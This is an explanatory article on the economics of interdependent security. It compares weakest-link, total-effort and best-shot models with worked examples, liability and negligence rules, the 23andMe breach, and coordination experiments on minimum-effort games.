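# Weakest-link and total-effort models of interdependent security, and what they imply for incentive design

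## How one user's security depends on the choices of others

Interdependent security is a field of economics and game theory that studies shared risks. When people or firms use the same network, each one's precautions change the risk to the others. Economists treat this shared protection as a public good, and they generally expect users who decide alone to provide too little of it. How users' efforts combine determines how large the shortfall is and whether a subsidy, a tax or a liability rule can correct it.

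A breach at 23andMe, a company that sells DNA tests to the public, is a simple example. Between April and September 2023, an attacker used passwords stolen from other websites to log in to 18,222 accounts, and from those accounts copied details of almost 7 million customers, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint investigation into a data breach at 23andMe* (2025). The attacker could reach so many people because an optional feature, DNA Relatives, displays in each account the profiles of 1,500 or 5,000 genetic relatives, including names, birth years and ethnic origins. The attacker did not get into any account whose owner had switched on multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password) or logged in through Google or Apple. But multi-factor authentication did not protect a profile its owner had shared, because anyone who logged in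 with a relative's reused password could read it.

About 78% of customers had neither safeguard. The company had left the second factor optional to keep logging in easy, so customers who wanted protection mainly had to accept a less convenient login. How much a customer's security depended on other users also varied with the kind of data. The cousin's password could not open a customer's raw DNA file, which required that customer's own login.

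### Effort, loss and spending

Naghizadeh and Liu (2015), in *A Tale of Two Mechanisms*, give the model in a general form. There are N users. User i chooses an effort x_i, which is zero or more, and pays h_i(x_i) for it. The user also bears an expected loss f_i(x), where x stands for the efforts of all N users together. The rule f_i is the user's risk function. Each user picks its own effort to minimise the sum of loss and spending:

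g_i(x) = f_i(x) + h_i(x_i)

Naghizadeh and Liu assume that spending rises with effort, and at least as fast at high levels of effort as at low ones. They also assume that more effort by anyone never increases loss, but that each additional unit of effort reduces loss by less than the one before, because no available measure stops every attack.

Effort can be a yes-or-no choice, such as whether to buy an antivirus program, or a matter of degree, such as how sensitive to make an intrusion detection system. A more sensitive setting raises more alarms, which someone has to be paid to check. Both examples come from *A Survey of Interdependent Information Security Games* by Laszka, Felegyhazi and Buttyan. The cases below treat effort as a matter of degree.

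### Ways for efforts to combine

Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* uses a city wall to explain the main risk functions. In the total-effort case, the wall's strength, and so the city's safety, depends on the sum of the builders' efforts. In the weakest-link case, each builder is responsible for one stretch and the enemy comes over at the lowest point, so only the smallest effort matters. In the best-shot case, the city has several walls and only the highest counts.

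Laszka and colleagues apply these functions to computer networks. Weakest link suits a company's outer defences, where an intruder needs only one gap. Total effort suits ordinary users, who suffer gradually more harm as others neglect their security, for example when poorly maintained machines send more spam. But the basic total-effort model assumes that every user affects all others equally, which Laszka and colleagues consider a severe limitation. In practice, people receive e-mail from only some users, and firms deal with particular partners.

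The weighted total-effort model allows a unit of effort to protect some users more than others. User i's protection is the sum of a_ij x_j over all users j, where x_j is user j's effort and the weight a_ij is how much a unit of that effort protects user i. The weights need not be symmetric. A small client may depend heavily on its payroll company's security, while the company hardly depends on the client's. A user's self-dependence is the weight on their own effort, a_ii, relative to the weights on other users' efforts.

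For calculation Naghizadeh and Liu use exponential losses and a constant price c for each unit of effort:

Weakest link: g_i(x) = exp(−min_j x_j) + c x_i

Weighted total effort: g_i(x) = exp(−Σ_j a_ij x_j) + c x_i

If no one makes any effort, the loss is exp(0) = 1, so the unit of money in both formulas is the amount a user stands to lose. Each extra unit of effort that counts in full removes about 63% of the remaining loss. Plain total effort is the case where every a_ij equals 1.

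### Three users with efforts 1, 2 and 3

Suppose users 1, 2 and 3 make efforts of 1, 2 and 3 respectively. In the weighted case, user 3 supplies the other two. Each user's own effort has weight 1, user 3's effort also protects users 1 and 2 with weight 0.5, and all other weights are zero. The table gives each user's expected loss, followed by how much the three users' total expected loss falls if one user adds one unit of effort.

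| Risk function | Loss of each user | User 1 adds a unit | User 2 adds a unit | User 3 adds a unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest link | 0.368 | 0.698 | 0 | 0 |
| Total effort | 0.0025 | 0.0047 | 0.0047 | 0.0047 |
| Weighted total effort | 0.082, 0.030 and 0.050 | 0.052 | 0.019 | 0.076 |
| Best shot | 0.050 | 0 | 0 | 0.094 |

Under weakest link, users 2 and 3 have wasted part of their money, because their losses are the same as if they had stopped at 1. Nothing they add will help until user 1 adds more. Under total effort, it makes no difference who adds the unit. In the weighted case, the most valuable unit comes from user 3 because it also protects two other users, even though user 3 is already the best protected of the three by its own effort.

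Comparisons along a row are more meaningful than comparisons down a column. Total effort looks extremely safe only because the formula adds 1, 2 and 3 to get 6. Laszka and colleagues instead define total effort as the average, which is 2 here and gives each user a loss of 0.135. Using the average changes the size of the losses, but the three users' efforts remain interchangeable.

Suppose a unit of effort costs 0.05. In the weighted case, another unit from user 3 would save the group 0.076, more than its cost. But only 0.031 of that saving goes to user 3, so user 3 does not make the extra effort. Most incentive schemes in this field are meant to address this difference between the group's saving and the user's own.

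### What users choose and what would be best

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no user gains by changing only their own. *Closing the Price of Anarchy Gap in the Interdependent Security Game* (2013) proves that, under standard assumptions, an unregulated security game has at least one such equilibrium. The social optimum is the set of efforts that minimises users' total losses and spending.

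The two differ because of what each user leaves out of account. In equilibrium a user who invests at all stops when one more unit would save that user exactly what it costs:

−∂f_i/∂x_i = h_i′(x_i)

At the social optimum the savings of every user j enter the condition:

−Σ_j ∂f_j/∂x_i = h_i′(x_i)

The price of anarchy is the total cost at the worst Nash equilibrium divided by the total cost at the social optimum, so a value of 1 means that nothing is lost by letting users choose for themselves. Some authors use a different equilibrium in the numerator. Naghizadeh and Liu, for example, use the symmetric one, in which identical users all make the same effort.

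With the same three users, plain total effort and a price of 0.05, each user is willing to add effort until the sum reaches ln(1/0.05), or about 3.0, and the total cost is then 0.300. The total cost would be lowest, at 0.255, with a sum of ln(3/0.05), or about 4.1. The price of anarchy is therefore about 1.18. The users can divide the equilibrium effort among themselves in any way. For example, user 1 may make the whole effort and bear a cost of 0.20, while the other two invest nothing and bear 0.05 each.

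Those two are free riders, users who invest nothing and rely on the efforts of others. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *The Free Rider Problem*, Cullity defines the wider problem as one where each person's incentive not to contribute endangers a group's efficient production of a good. By this definition, a free rider problem can exist without any free riders, because the incentive may be so strong that nobody produces anything for others to rely on.

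Under weakest link, the same three users cannot free ride, because if one of them invests nothing, everyone's loss is 1, including that user's. Any common effort from zero up to about 3.0 is an equilibrium, since no user gains by investing more or less than the others. The best equilibrium, with all three at 3.0, is also the social optimum and has a total cost of 0.60. The worst, with all three at zero, has a total cost of 3.00, so the price of anarchy is about 5. Cullity separates collective action problems, in which interests conflict, from coordination problems, in which people want the same outcome but lack the information to reach it together. With identical users, weakest link is a coordination problem, so paying people to stop free riding may not address it.

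This kind of protection is also non-excludable, meaning that nobody can withhold its benefits from those who do not pay. This matters when a regulator proposes a scheme of taxes and rewards. Naghizadeh and Liu contrast security with transmission power in a communication system, which an operator can refuse to allocate to anyone outside the scheme. A user who stays out of a security scheme still benefits from the lower risk that its members create, and so will pay less to join.

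### From dykes to computer systems

The standard economic model of a public good adds up what people contribute. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer treated addition as one rule among several and coined the term "social composition function" for any such rule. His best-known illustration was a low-lying island called Anarchia, where each inhabitant builds a dyke along a piece of the coast and the sea comes in over the lowest one. According to Varian, Hirshleifer identified the range of equilibria possible under the weakest-link rule and found that the shortfall under total effort grows with the number of contributors.

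There are intermediate cases between these rules. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, a correction to a diagram in the earlier article, Hirshleifer (1985) ranked contributions from smallest to largest and gave each rank a weight. If every weight is 1, the result is the ordinary sum; if the smallest contribution has weight 1 and the rest have zero, it is weakest link. A user whose contribution overtakes another's takes over that user's weight, whereas the dependence weights a_ij stay with particular pairs of users whatever they do.

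A single formula also covers the whole range. Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, studied the level of a public good given by

G = (Σ_j β_j x_j^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where the β_j are positive weights and ρ governs how well one person's effort can stand in for another's. At ρ = 1 this is a weighted sum. For the efforts 1, 2 and 3, with all β_j equal to 1, it gives 6. At ρ = −10 it gives 0.9999, practically the minimum, and at ρ = 10 it gives 3.005, practically the maximum. Real networks presumably lie somewhere between the pure cases, and the formula is a way of asking how much a conclusion depends on the extreme.

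In *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, Brooks objected to the island example because an inhabitant could build a dyke around all of his own land, including the inland side, so that his neighbour's low dyke could not flood him. The objection is fair and also applies to networks. A 23andMe customer could leave DNA Relatives switched off, but would then not find any relatives. The weakest-link model fits a user's position only when this kind of isolation is impossible or too burdensome.

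Varian applied the three rules to computer systems, whose reliability depends on teams of programmers and administrators. Earlier work on alliances such as NATO had paid much attention to income differences between members, but Varian focused on costs, benefits and the probability of failure. He used the model to ask who makes the effort and which liability rule would correct it. Researchers still build on these rules. *BRAID* (2026) trains neural networks to predict the equilibria of security games. It uses a matrix of dependence weights in which every user's own weight is 1, and combines efforts both by weighted addition and by a formula of the Cornes and Hartley type.

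### What the basic model assumes

Users in the basic model choose their efforts once, all at the same time. They know one another's costs and risk functions. They are risk-neutral, so they treat a small chance of ruin as no worse than a certain loss of the same expected size.

Full knowledge is probably the least realistic of these assumptions. Laszka and colleagues point out that firms under-report security incidents, which makes it hard to judge anyone's effort fairly. A firm may not even know its own position. In August 2023, 23andMe received a message from someone who claimed to have stolen its customers' data, and its security team concluded that the claim was a hoax, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada. The model's equilibria are best read as what well-informed users would do, and they are useful mainly for seeing where incentives fail even when nobody lacks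 information.

The models treat attackers as a constant threat. This holds even for weakest link, where an intruder looks for the least protected machine, because the intrusion harms every user alike. If attackers can choose whom to harm, one defender's investment redirects attacks towards others, as *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) argues, and defenders may spend too much instead of too little.

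## Two builders and one wall: Varian's comparison

Varian published the comparison of risk functions in 2004 as a chapter in *Economics of Information Security*. Most of the chapter concerns two agents, who may differ in how much they have at stake and in their cost of effort. These differences determine who exerts effort in the total-effort case and explain why even the best weakest-link equilibrium can fall short of the social optimum.

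Call the agents builders, and suppose that their wall holds with probability P(F). Under total effort, F is x_1 + x_2. Under weakest link, it is the smaller of x_1 and x_2. Builder i gains v_i if the wall holds and pays c_i for each unit of effort, so the builder's expected payoff is

P(F) v_i − c_i x_i

The example throughout uses P(F) = 1 − exp(−F), with v_1 = 5 and c_1 = 1 for builder 1, and v_2 = 40 and c_2 = 4 for builder 2. Builder 2 has eight times as much to lose and pays four times as much per unit of effort. Maximising a builder's payoff is the same as minimising v_i exp(−F) + c_i x_i, the builder's expected loss plus spending. This is the exponential game of the previous section, with a separate stake and price for each builder.

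### Total effort

A builder working alone adds effort until the last unit is worth exactly what it costs:

v_i exp(−x) = c_i, which gives x = ln(v_i / c_i)

Builder 1 would stop at ln 5, or 1.61, and builder 2 at ln 10, or 2.30. When the two efforts are added together, builder 2 gains by adding effort whenever the sum is below 2.30, and builder 1 gains by cutting back whenever it is above 1.61. In the only stable outcome, builder 2 makes the whole effort of 2.30 and builder 1 makes none.

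In general, according to Varian, the agent with the highest ratio of benefit to cost, v_i/c_i, determines the system's reliability, and the others free-ride. If the ratios are equal, the builders can divide the same total effort in any way, as the three identical users in the previous section could.

A unit of effort protects the group's combined stakes of 45 whoever supplies it, so the cheaper builder, Builder 1, should supply all of it. Builder 1 should continue until 45 exp(−x) = 1, which gives x = ln 45, or 3.81. In equilibrium there is too little effort, and the more expensive builder supplies it. Equilibrium effort is always too low in the total-effort model, because the optimum counts everyone's stakes and uses the lowest available cost. The more expensive builder does the work only when that builder has the higher ratio.

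In this example, having the wrong builder adds more to the total cost than having too little effort. The total cost is 13.71 in equilibrium and 4.81 at the optimum, a price of anarchy of about 2.9. If builder 1 made the same effort of 2.30 instead of builder 2, the total would fall to 6.80. Raising the effort to 3.81 would then save only another 2.00.

The all-or-nothing division of work depends on constant unit costs. If each further unit cost more than the last, both builders might contribute, because each could build the first units cheaply. Azouvi and Hicks, in *Decentralisation Conscious Players And System Reliability*, point out that constant unit costs also leave out fixed costs, but they consider the assumption realistic for some expenses, such as electricity at a set price per kilowatt-hour.

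Azouvi and Hicks focus on cryptocurrencies and other decentralised systems, where relying on a single contributor defeats the purpose of decentralisation. To model players who care about how evenly effort is spread, they replace the sum of efforts with the sum divided by the largest effort. In every equilibrium, two such players contribute equal amounts, which can be anything up to half the smaller of their benefit-cost ratios.

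In this example, best shot, where only the highest wall counts, has a second equilibrium in which the builder with the lower ratio builds the wall. If builder 1 has put up a wall of 1.61, builder 2 does better by relying on it, for an expected payoff of 32.00, than by building a higher one, for at most 26.79. Total effort lacks this second equilibrium, although Varian treats the two cases as equivalent.

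### Weakest link

Under weakest link, each builder matches the other's effort, up to the level he or she would choose alone. Builder 1's best reply is the smaller of x_2 and ln 5 (about 1.61), and builder 2's is the smaller of x_1 and 2.30. Any effort level from zero to ln 5 is therefore an equilibrium if both builders choose it.

Under weakest link, the builder with the lowest benefit-cost ratio sets the upper limit on the range of equilibria, whereas under total effort the builder with the highest ratio determines how much effort is made. Varian regards the top of the weakest-link range as the natural outcome, since both builders prefer it to every other equilibrium. Experiments can test whether people reach it.

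Both builders must work to raise the whole wall by one unit, at a joint cost of 5. The optimum solves 45 exp(−x) = 5, so each builder should make an effort of ln 9, or about 2.20. The table compares the outcomes. Costs are expected losses plus spending, and all figures are rounded.

| Outcome | Effort | Chance that the wall holds | Cost to builder 1 | Cost to builder 2 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
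| Total effort, equilibrium | Builder 2 alone, 2.30 | 90% | 0.50 | 13.21 | 13.71 |
| Total effort, optimum | Builder 1 alone, 3.81 | 98% | 3.92 | 0.89 | 4.81 |
| Weakest link, worst equilibrium | None | 0% | 5.00 | 40.00 | 45.00 |
| Weakest link, best equilibrium | 1.61 each | 80% | 2.61 | 14.44 | 17.05 |
| Weakest link, optimum | 2.20 each | 89% | 2.75 | 13.23 | 15.99 |

Even the optimal wall is less safe under weakest link than under total effort, because both builders must work, not just the cheaper one. The price of anarchy is about 2.8, nearly the same as under total effort, but for a different reason. It is high mostly because the builders can get stuck at zero effort, since the best equilibrium costs only 7% more than the optimum.

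### Why unequal builders stop too early

Identical builders would not have this 7% problem, just as the best equilibrium was optimal for the three identical users in the previous section. Each of two identical builders has half the stakes and pays half the cost of raising the wall, so each wants to stop at the height that is best for the group. The group's condition, 2v exp(−x) = 2c, has the same solution as each builder's, v exp(−x) = c. The argument works for any number of identical builders.

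In the example, builder 1 has one ninth of the stakes but pays one fifth of the cost, so builder 1 stops short of the optimum. Builder 2, who has eight ninths of the stakes and pays four fifths of the cost, would like to go slightly past the optimum, to 2.30, but cannot do so alone.

Two builders want the same wall if their benefit-cost ratios are equal, even if one has less at stake and lower costs. When the ratios differ, the group's ratio, (v_1 + v_2)/(c_1 + c_2), always lies between them, as 9 lies between 5 and 10 in the example. The builder with the lower ratio therefore wants to stop short of the group's optimum.

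A payment between the builders could close the gap. Moving from 1.61 to 2.20 makes builder 1 worse off by 0.14 and builder 2 better off by 1.20, so both would gain if builder 2 paid builder 1 an amount between these figures. Caparrós and Finus (2020), in *Public good agreements under the weakest‐link technology*, find the same pattern in agreements to supply public goods. Players need to coordinate their policies only when they are asymmetric, and they fail to do so without transfers. With transfers, asymmetry may even help cooperation.

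### Adding builders

Larger groups tend to contain both lower-cost and higher-cost builders. Suppose everyone has the same stake v but costs differ. The builder with the lowest cost decides the outcome under total effort, while the builder with the highest cost decides it in the best weakest-link equilibrium. The deciding builder, whose cost is c, stops when v exp(−x) = c, so the wall fails with probability c/v.

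The next table gives the average probability of failure when each builder has a stake of 10 and a cost drawn at random between 1 and 4, with all values equally likely.

| Number of builders | Total effort, equilibrium | Total effort, optimum | Weakest link, best equilibrium | Weakest link, optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 20% | 10% | 30% | 25% |
| 9 | 13% | 1.4% | 37% | 25% |

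Varian concludes that adding agents makes systems more reliable under total effort and less reliable under weakest link. The total-effort result holds only because a larger group is more likely to include a builder with a low cost of effort. If all builders are identical, the equilibrium total effort stays the same however many there are, while the optimal total effort keeps rising because each unit protects more people. Under weakest link, the optimal effort depends on the average cost, so a larger group need not be less safe if somebody can get the members with the highest costs to make that effort.

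These results can guide hiring in software development. A program's correctness can depend on its most careless programmer, while testing for vulnerabilities depends more on the sum of the testers' work. According to *The Economics of Information Security*, the Berkman Klein Center's summary of an article by Ross Anderson and Tyler Moore, software companies should therefore hire more testers and fewer but more competent programmers. Real projects combine the weakest-link and total-effort cases, since testers catch some of the careless programmer's mistakes. The direction of the advice is probably right, but the model does not show how many testers or programmers to hire.

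### Building in turn

So far, both builders have chosen at the same time. If one goes first and the other can see the result, the first builder can deliberately leave work for the second.

Under total effort, if builder 1 goes first, builder 1 builds nothing, knowing that builder 2 will then build 2.30, and the outcome is the same as before. If builder 2 goes first, builder 2 has two options worth considering: build 2.30 and expect a payoff of 26.79, or build nothing, leave builder 1 to build 1.61, and expect 32.00. Builder 2 therefore builds nothing, and the chance that the wall holds drops from 90% to 80%. Building nothing is better for builder 2 only because builder 1 has enough at stake to build a useful wall. If v_1 were below about 3.0, builder 2 would do better to build.

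Varian shows that a total-effort system is never more reliable when agents move in turn than when they move at once, and may be less reliable. Varian advises that the agent with the lower benefit-cost ratio should move first to get the most security. In the example that is builder 1, yet the total cost is 13.71 when builder 1 goes first and 10.61 when builder 2 does. The wall is lower when builder 2 goes first, but the group's total cost is also lower because the cheaper builder makes the wall. Varian's advice maximises reliability, but when costs differ, it can conflict with minimising total cost.

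Gächter, Nosenzo and colleagues (2009), in *Sequential versus simultaneous contributions to public goods*, tested the theory of moving in turn in a two-person experiment. In one version of the game, total contributions were lower when people moved in turn than when they moved at the same time, as the theory predicts. But people divided the work less unequally than predicted, and those who went first did not get the predicted advantage. In an earlier version of the paper, the researchers attributed this to some second movers, who punished low contributions by giving less than their own interest required, which led first movers to give more. A builder who plans to leave the work to a neighbour may therefore face a risk that the model leaves out.

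Taking turns helps more under weakest link. The builder who goes first knows that the second will match any effort up to the second builder's own limit. Builder 1 therefore chooses 1.61 when going first. Builder 2 would choose the same, because builder 1 will not match anything higher. All the lower equilibria disappear, but effort still falls short of the optimum of 2.20 because the order of moves does not change what builder 1 has at stake.

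Builders might also commit to a rule instead of a fixed effort. *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (2025) examines players who commit in advance to how they will respond to one another, for example through a program that automatically carries out the commitment. In weakest-link games, the notable rule is to match the lowest effort among the others, and the paper presents such commitments as a way to overcome a lack of trust. In the wall example, builder 1 would still have no reason to promise to match any effort above 1.61.

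### A fine under total effort

Varian's remedy for total effort is to fine the agent with the lowest cost an amount equal to the others' loss. If the wall fails, builder 1 pays v_2, and therefore chooses x_1 to maximise

v_1 P(x_1 + x_2) − v_2 [1 − P(x_1 + x_2)] − c_1 x_1

The first-order condition is

(v_1 + v_2) P′(x_1 + x_2) = c_1

which is also the condition for the social optimum. Varian's paper prints a plus sign in front of v_2, which would turn the fine into a reward for failure. The first-order condition, which the paper states correctly, requires a minus.

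In the example, the fine is 40. Adding the loss of 5 brings builder 1's stake to 45, which is reason to build to 3.81. Builder 2 is content with any wall above 2.30 and adds nothing.

The effect of a fine depends on which builder pays it. A fine of 5 on builder 2 alone would raise the effort only from 2.30 to 2.42, and the total cost would hardly change, from 13.71 to 13.68, because the expensive builder would still build the whole wall. A regulator could instead fine each builder the other's loss, which requires knowing how much each loses when the wall fails but not which one is cheaper. Both would then have 45 at stake, so builder 1, the cheaper one, would want the higher wall and would again build 3.81 alone.

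The fine raises builder 1's expected cost from 0.50 to 4.81. The fine works only if builder 1 cannot avoid it by leaving. Taxes on network users have the same problem.

### Why strict liability fails under weakest link

Under strict liability, whoever causes harm must always compensate the victim, however careful he or she was. Suppose that builder 1 pays the 40 to builder 2 and not to the state. Builder 2 then ends up with v_2 whether or not the wall holds:

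v_2 P + v_2 (1 − P) − c_2 x_2 = v_2 − c_2 x_2

The only term builder 2 can still influence is the cost of effort, so builder 2 makes no effort. Shavell explains in *Liability for Accidents* (2008) that fully compensated victims have no incentive to take care.

Under total effort, this does no harm, because builder 2 should make no effort anyway. Varian calls the result delicate. In a more general model, the payment would distort the victim's behaviour, and a large enough payment might lead victims to seek injury. Varian also expects each system failure to attract many plaintiffs, all asking for as much as they could get.

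Under weakest link, the wall needs both builders. With compensation, builder 2 stops work, so the lowest point falls to zero and builder 1's effort becomes useless. Neither builds anything, and the total cost is 45, compared with the 17.05 that the builders could reach without any rule.

Making the builders liable to each other doesn't solve the problem either. Each would receive full compensation for their own loss and pay for the other's, so they would in effect swap stakes. Builder 2 would then weigh a loss of only 5 against a unit cost of 4, and would build no more than 0.22.

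### A negligence rule

Under a negligence rule, a court sets a standard of due care, and only those who fall below it have to pay. *Closing the Price of Anarchy Gap in the Interdependent Security Game* describes a similar rule for computer networks, in which a user pays a penalty after a security incident only if it had invested less than a set threshold.

Let the court set the standard at the optimal effort x*, which is 2.20 in the example. Suppose that builder 2 meets it. Builder 1 has no reason to exceed the standard, since the extra height would be wasted. Below the standard, builder 1 has to pay for builder 2's loss and so maximises

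v_1 P(x_1) − v_2 [1 − P(x_1)] − c_1 x_1

Varian's paper has the wrong sign here too, and again the derivative is the correct one for a minus:

(v_1 + v_2) P′(x_1) − c_1

At x*, the first term equals c_1 + c_2. Below x*, it is larger, because early units of effort raise the probability of success by more than later ones. The derivative is therefore greater than c_2, so builder 1 gains from more effort up to the standard. The same reasoning applies to builder 2 when builder 1 meets the standard.

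Each builder's expected cost also drops suddenly at the standard, because liability ends there. Builder 1's cost drops from 7.20 to 2.75 on reaching 2.20. Builder 2's drops from 13.79 to 13.23.

In a footnote, Varian adds that many other equilibria remain and that the standard helps by serving as a focal point, an outcome each builder can expect the other to choose. In the example, however, the rule eliminates the equilibria in which both builders make the same effort below the standard. Suppose that neither builder does anything. Builder 1 owes 40 and can avoid the debt by spending 2.20 to meet the standard, even though the wall will still fail. Builder 2, now the only negligent one, faces a cost of 45 and can reduce it to 13.23 by meeting the standard too. The same argument applies to every other common effort below 2.20. This agrees with Shavell's account of the standard model of accidents,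 in which optimal care by both sides is the only equilibrium under a negligence rule.

Varian concludes that under weakest link "one must use a negligence rule", which is a little too strong. Shavell describes another rule that leads both sides to take optimal care, strict liability with a defence of contributory negligence. Builder 1 would have to compensate builder 2 unless builder 2 had fallen below the standard, so builder 2 would have to build to qualify for compensation. Under both rules, a careless victim gets nothing from a careful injurer.

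Both builders lose when the wall fails, whereas only one side suffers harm in Shavell's version. Dharmapala and Hoffmann (2002), in *Bilateral Accidents with Intrinsically Interdependent Costs of Precaution*, show that when both parties suffer harm, all negligence-based rules lead to optimal care as long as both can sue for their losses.

Their result covers a case that Varian's model leaves out, in which one party's carelessness also makes care more expensive for the other. For instance, a driver who weaves between lanes makes it harder for others to keep a safe distance. When this happens and only one side suffers harm and can sue, none of the standard rules is enough, because courts can shift the losses from an accident but not the costs of avoiding it.

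### What courts need to know and what builders can pay

Under strict liability, a court only has to observe the harm. Under a negligence rule, Shavell notes, the court must also work out the optimal level of care and observe the actual level. In the wall example, working out the optimal level requires knowing both builders' stakes and costs, and how effort affects the probability of failure.

A moderate mistake in setting the standard may do little harm. If the court set it at 2.50 instead of 2.20, both builders would still comply, and the total cost would rise only from the optimal 15.99 to 16.19. Mistakes in observing effort may cause more trouble, because careful builders can then be found negligent and may overspend to protect themselves. Firms that under-report security incidents make such mistakes more likely.

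Liability also requires identifying the person responsible. If an injurer escapes liability half the time, Shavell's formula calls for damages of twice the harm, so the fine on builder 1 would be 80. Many people could not pay that much. People and firms often cause harm that far exceeds their assets, and those who cannot pay in full have too little reason to be careful, which Shavell calls the judgment-proof problem.

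The two remedies differ in how well they withstand this problem. Under total effort, the fine achieves nothing if builder 1 cannot pay 5. Builder 1 still wants a lower wall than builder 2 does, and builder 2 goes on building alone. Under weakest link, builder 1 will keep to the due-care standard as long as builder 2 does and builder 1 can pay damages of about 0.8, a small fraction of the 40 at issue, because meeting the standard removes the whole liability at once. But if builder 1 cannot pay 2.20, paying damages is cheaper than building when builder 2 has built nothing. Zero effort by both is then an equilibrium again, and Varian's footnote applies after all.

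Real cases can differ greatly from the example of two solvent builders. In the 23andMe breach, customers who had reused their passwords exposed the data of millions of other people, and hardly any of those customers could have paid for the harm. Shavell lists vicarious liability among the possible responses to the judgment-proof problem. It falls on a party with some control over the person who cannot pay. 23andMe fits that description because it could have required a second proof of identity from every customer.

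Going to court is also expensive. Shavell cites estimates that administrative costs average a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. Safety regulation and taxes based on expected harm do not require injurers to own enough to cover an actual disaster, but the authorities generally must pay to run them even when nothing goes wrong.

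## How people and language models play the weakest-link game

Varian expected builders under weakest link to settle on the highest-effort equilibrium, because everyone is better off there. Experiments suggest that two people who keep playing together often reach it, but that larger groups tend to fall to the lowest-effort one.

### The minimum-effort experiment

*Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) reports the classic test. Undergraduates at Texas A&M University each chose an effort from 1 to 7, without talking to one another. In each round, a student received 60 cents, plus 20 cents for every unit of the group's lowest effort, minus 10 cents for every unit of the student's own effort. The students then learned the lowest effort and chose again. The table gives some of the payoffs in dollars.

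| Student's own effort | Lowest effort in the group is 7 | Lowest is 4 | Lowest is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.30 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 4 | – | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 1 | – | – | 0.70 |

Any effort level is an equilibrium if everyone chooses it, and everyone does best at 7. In groups of 14 to 16 students, choices varied widely at first and then fell quickly. Crawford (1991) reports in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* that 72% of the students had reached effort 1 within ten rounds.

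Pairs played for the same payoffs with very different results. When partners stayed together, 90% of the students reached effort 7 within seven rounds. When the experimenters formed new pairs every round, efforts showed no clear trend. Small groups therefore help, but keeping the same partner also matters, probably because a high effort in one round can encourage that partner to make one in the next.

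In a larger group, each student needs more confidence in every other member to choose high effort. Suppose each student considers only efforts 1 and 7. Compared with choosing 1, choosing 7 earns 60 cents more if everyone else chooses 7 and 60 cents less if anyone does not, so it pays only if the chance that all the others choose 7 is at least one half. In a pair, that means 50% confidence in the partner, but in a group of 15 whose members choose independently, it means about 95% confidence in each of the other 14.

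Crawford attributes the collapse to strategic uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about what other players will do. The students evidently understood the payoffs. When the experimenters made effort free, 84% of students in the large groups chose effort 7 immediately, and 96% had done so by the fifth round. When effort cost 10 cents again, 84% chose effort 1 within five rounds.

Making effort free amounts to a full subsidy, and the benefit ended when the subsidy did. But these groups had seen effort collapse before the subsidy began, so a group without that experience might have kept its effort up for longer.

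The payoff rule, as well as group size, helps explain the decline. In a related experiment by the same researchers, payoffs depended on the median effort in groups of nine, and nearly every group settled at its first-round median. One careless player hardly changes a median, but under the weakest-link rule, a single player who drops to effort 1 makes effort 1 the best choice for everyone else, so the large groups ended up at the lowest effort wherever they had started.

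### Pledges, partners and known targets

*All It Takes Is One* (2021) compares a weakest-link game with one that sums contributions, both played in groups of ten. Students in Vienna each had 20 tokens to keep or contribute, and every member of a group lost €15 if the group missed its target. In the weakest-link game, each member had to contribute at least 15 tokens. In the summed version, the group needed 150 tokens in total, so some members could make up for others who contributed less.

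In other groups, the target was uncertain. It could be anything from 10 to 20 tokens per person under weakest link, or from 100 to 200 tokens in total when contributions were summed. Everyone first played one round without communicating or learning the result. The experimenters then formed new groups, whose members announced non-binding pledges and proposals before contributing. The table gives the average chance of reaching the target.

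| Rule and target | Without pledges | With pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest link, known target | 30% | 90% |
| Weakest link, uncertain target | 2% | 15% |
| Summed contributions, known target | 30% | 60% |
| Summed contributions, uncertain target | 37% | 50% |

Pledges helped in every case, and most under weakest link with a known target, where 77% of the students contributed exactly what they had pledged. Under weakest link, students have no reason to break their pledge if the others will keep theirs, but they can free-ride when contributions are summed.

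Uncertainty about the target hurt groups by changing how a small minority of students behaved. Average contributions under weakest link hardly changed, but 5% of the students now gave nothing. If such students are spread at random, about 40% of groups of ten will contain at least one. In the experiment, 40% of the groups were certain to fail because someone had contributed less than the lowest possible target.

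These results favour precise security standards over vague ones. People can more easily predict what others are likely to do under a rule that every account must have a second proof of identity than under a duty to take "reasonable" precautions. Varian's due-care standard would help in the same way. Pledges are less dependable. In an earlier experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg, in which contributions were summed and the target was uncertain, people gave only about half of what they had promised.

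Letting players choose their partners may also help. *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* lists only a few experiments in which groups coordinated on the efficient outcome, including work by Riedl, Rohde and Strobel in which players chose whom to interact with. Firms can sometimes do the same by dropping a careless supplier, but 23andMe customers cannot choose the relatives whose security affects theirs.

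### From the laboratory to security budgets

In a typical two-hour session of the 1990 experiment, a student could earn between $5.74 and $35.30. That is probably enough to make people think about their choices, but the students did not risk financial ruin.

The balance between gain and risk may matter more than the size of the stakes. For the identical users of the first section, a unit of effort costs 5% of the potential loss. A user who makes an effort of 3.0 instead of none gains 0.80 if everyone else does the same, and loses 0.15 if somebody does nothing. The effort is therefore worthwhile if there is at least a 16% chance that all the others make it. In a group of 15, this requires 88% confidence in each of the others, compared with 95% in the laboratory game.

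So cheap protection makes coordination easier than it was for the students, but a large number of users can cancel that advantage. With 1,000 users, each would need to be 99.8% confident that every other user will protect. Cheap protection therefore probably helps a consortium of a few firms much more than a public network.

Students also learned the lowest effort after every round, whereas a firm may learn of a partner's neglect only after an incident, and perhaps not even then. This lack of feedback could slow the decline in effort, because nobody sees the first lapse, but it also leaves careful firms with little evidence that their partners are careful too.

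The laboratory results are probably too optimistic because the players have equal payoffs. When builders are unequal, as in Varian's example, the trust that pledges can create does not give the builder with the lowest benefit-cost ratio a reason to build up to the group's optimum.

### Users who misjudge probabilities

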